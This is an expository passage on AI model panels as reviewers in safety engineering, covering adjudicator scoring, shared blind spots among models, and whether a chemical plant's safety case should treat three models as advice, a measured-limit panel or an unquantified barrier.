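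### AI judges in safety work

Clegg and colleagues at the University of York built a small demonstration set in an imaginary hospital clinic. One AI agent plays the anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks before surgery. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries. An adjudicator agent compares the summaries and gives a score out of 100. Coverage of the risks the specialist identified and handling of critical items count for 30% each, and accuracy, ordering and practical advice make up the other 40%.

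If the anaesthetist's summary omits a critical item that a specialist found, the adjudicator caps the score at 69 and sends the case to a person. Without the cap, a summary that was perfect except for one missing vital warning could still score about 80. Low agreement between the agents can also trigger human review.

Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, and they criticise their own scoring. They instructed the adjudicator to "penalise" inaccuracies but did not specify by how much, and its explanation of a score did not prove that it had calculated the score that way. They want traceable program code to do the arithmetic. Even perfect arithmetic would not produce a warning if the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agent both overlooked the patient's earlier bleomycin treatment, because their summaries would agree.

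Yu and colleagues studied AI review of structured safety arguments, but could not measure its accuracy because there was no public answer key. Four models from 2024 and 2025 produced 960 reviews of four assurance cases, and one of the researchers rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 when given a worked example and step-by-step instructions, while the four models' averages ranged from 2.9 to 3.6 with a plain prompt. These ratings describe how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, so they cannot be converted into a miss rate.

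The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels in a case, but sometimes missed others. They also missed some goals explicitly marked as undeveloped. In a case for a drug infusion pump, two goals had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had supporting evidence, although one did. Current models may do much better, but a missing hazard would not be visible on the page as these faults in the cases were.

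### Why disagreement is worth more than agreement

If one model reports a missing hazard and another reports none, at least one of them is wrong, however similar they are. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, because models that share a blind spot can make the same mistake. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was wrong far more often on disputed items than on unanimous ones, but unanimity was still far from proof that the verdict was correct.

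An alarm is also easier to check than a clean report, because an engineer can look for the reported hazard in the drawings.

A specific finding, rather than an overall grade, should trigger human review. Yu and colleagues' models gave the assurance cases similar average grades, but they agreed on individual grades about as often as chance would predict. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A rule that required human review whenever grades differed would therefore require it almost every time. Different grades also don't mean that the models have different blind spots, since all four missed some of the duplicated labels and undeveloped goals.

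People should still audit a random sample of unanimous cases, which no disagreement trigger would send to them.

### Three ways to credit the panel

The safety case for the chemical plant could treat the three models as one source of advice, as a panel with a measured limit on how often they fail together, or as an extra barrier with no numerical claim about its reliability.

| Treatment | Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Credit left |
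|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Qualified engineers reviewed the analysis and judged it complete | The engineers' review, with their answers to the models' comments | They looked less carefully because the models were also checking | None for the models |
| Measured limit | The panel misses fewer than 6.4% of gaps like those tested, with 95% confidence | A joint test on 300 incomplete analyses | Real gaps are harder to find than the tested ones | A lower chance that a hazard is missing |
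| Barrier without a number | Three different models search for gaps, and an engineer resolves every alarm | The design of the process, and real gaps it has found | All three models miss the most dangerous hazard | An extra check, with no other check removed |

#### As advice

If three models only advise, they count as one source of evidence, however often they agree. Counting them this way requires no joint test of the models and no argument that they are independent, and the safety claim still holds if a supplier replaces one of them. It also fits the aviation rules for tools, under which an unqualified checker can be useful but earns no credit.

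If the panel's output is treated as advice, the engineers must still do the whole review, even if the panel is very good. Automation bias may make the plant less safe while the safety claim stays the same, so the engineers should record their verdict before they see the panel's. For most teams with only a few successful trials, the evidence supports using the panel only as advice.

#### As a panel with a measured limit

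Suppose the company has collected 300 old analyses that each omitted a serious hazard that engineers discovered later. Model A, the best of the three, missed the omission in 30 of them, model B in 36 and model C in 45. All three missed it in 12, but if their misses were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.3% for A alone and 6.4% for the panel under the any-flag rule. On complete analyses, A raises a false alarm 20% of the time and the panel 40%.

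If one analysis in ten lacks a serious hazard before the AI review, the chance that one is still missing after the panel reports nothing is

0.1 × 0.064 / (0.1 × 0.064 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 1.2%.

Independence would have given 0.03%. The last column of this table shows what happens if a fifth of real gaps are of a kind that no model can find and that was absent from the test:

| Review that reported nothing | Chance that a hazard is missing | If a fifth of gaps escape every model |
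|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 10% | 10% |
| Model A alone | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| All three models | 1.2% | 4.4% |

In the last column, adding two more clean verdicts makes the analysis look slightly less likely to be complete, as in Littlewood and Wright's example. Models B and C often raise false alarms on complete analyses, so clean verdicts from both are slightly more likely when an analysis has a gap they cannot detect than when it is complete. The panel is still safer than A alone, because alarms from B and C lead engineers to gaps that A missed. If engineers resolve every alarm correctly, about 2.5 analyses in 100 would remain incomplete with the panel, compared with 3.1 with A alone.

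The main advantage of a measured limit is that it includes joint failures from every cause that occurred in the test, even causes nobody understands. Other people can also check it and prove it wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment has to quantify confidence in its claims. A company with results only for the separate models could still claim A's 13.3% for the panel under the any-flag rule.

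However, the result depends on numbers that the team may not know well. If two in ten analyses lack a hazard, rather than one in ten, the 1.2% becomes 2.6%. A precise figure can also lead people to overlook a justified worry. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers were seriously worried about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. The safety case should therefore show both columns of the table and claim the lower figures only if the team can explain why the tested gaps resemble real ones.

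#### As a barrier without a number

A panel that serves as a barrier, unlike one that only gives advice, has a stated place in the safety argument. The team must show that it uses models from different families, records each model's first verdict, and prevents anyone from approving the analysis while an alarm is open. If the team stops doing any of this, the safety case has to change.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from self-driving cars. The main AI system detects a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. A second AI system detects an unidentified obstruction and changes lanes. If it had not, a simple emergency brake would have stopped the car abruptly. Because the brake guarantees safety, the second AI system only has to reduce how often the brake is needed. Similarly, the three models could reduce the number of gaps that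 reach the plant's independent human reviewers, who would still carry out their full review.

This treatment suits a team that has good reasons to expect some benefit but no way to measure it. Its weakness is that people interpret the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials disagreed about what "fair chance" meant, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. A safety case that lists five "additional barriers" may persuade a reader even if all five depend on the same drawing. The team should therefore state in the case what the barriers share, and that no other check has been relaxed because of them.

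A team can start by using the panel for advice or as an unquantified barrier, and meanwhile gather data for a measured limit by recording every model's first verdict and any hazard found later. This would be slow. If one analysis in ten omits a serious hazard, collecting 300 such cases would take about 3,000 analyses. One plant is unlikely to produce nearly that many, so companies would have to pool their analyses.
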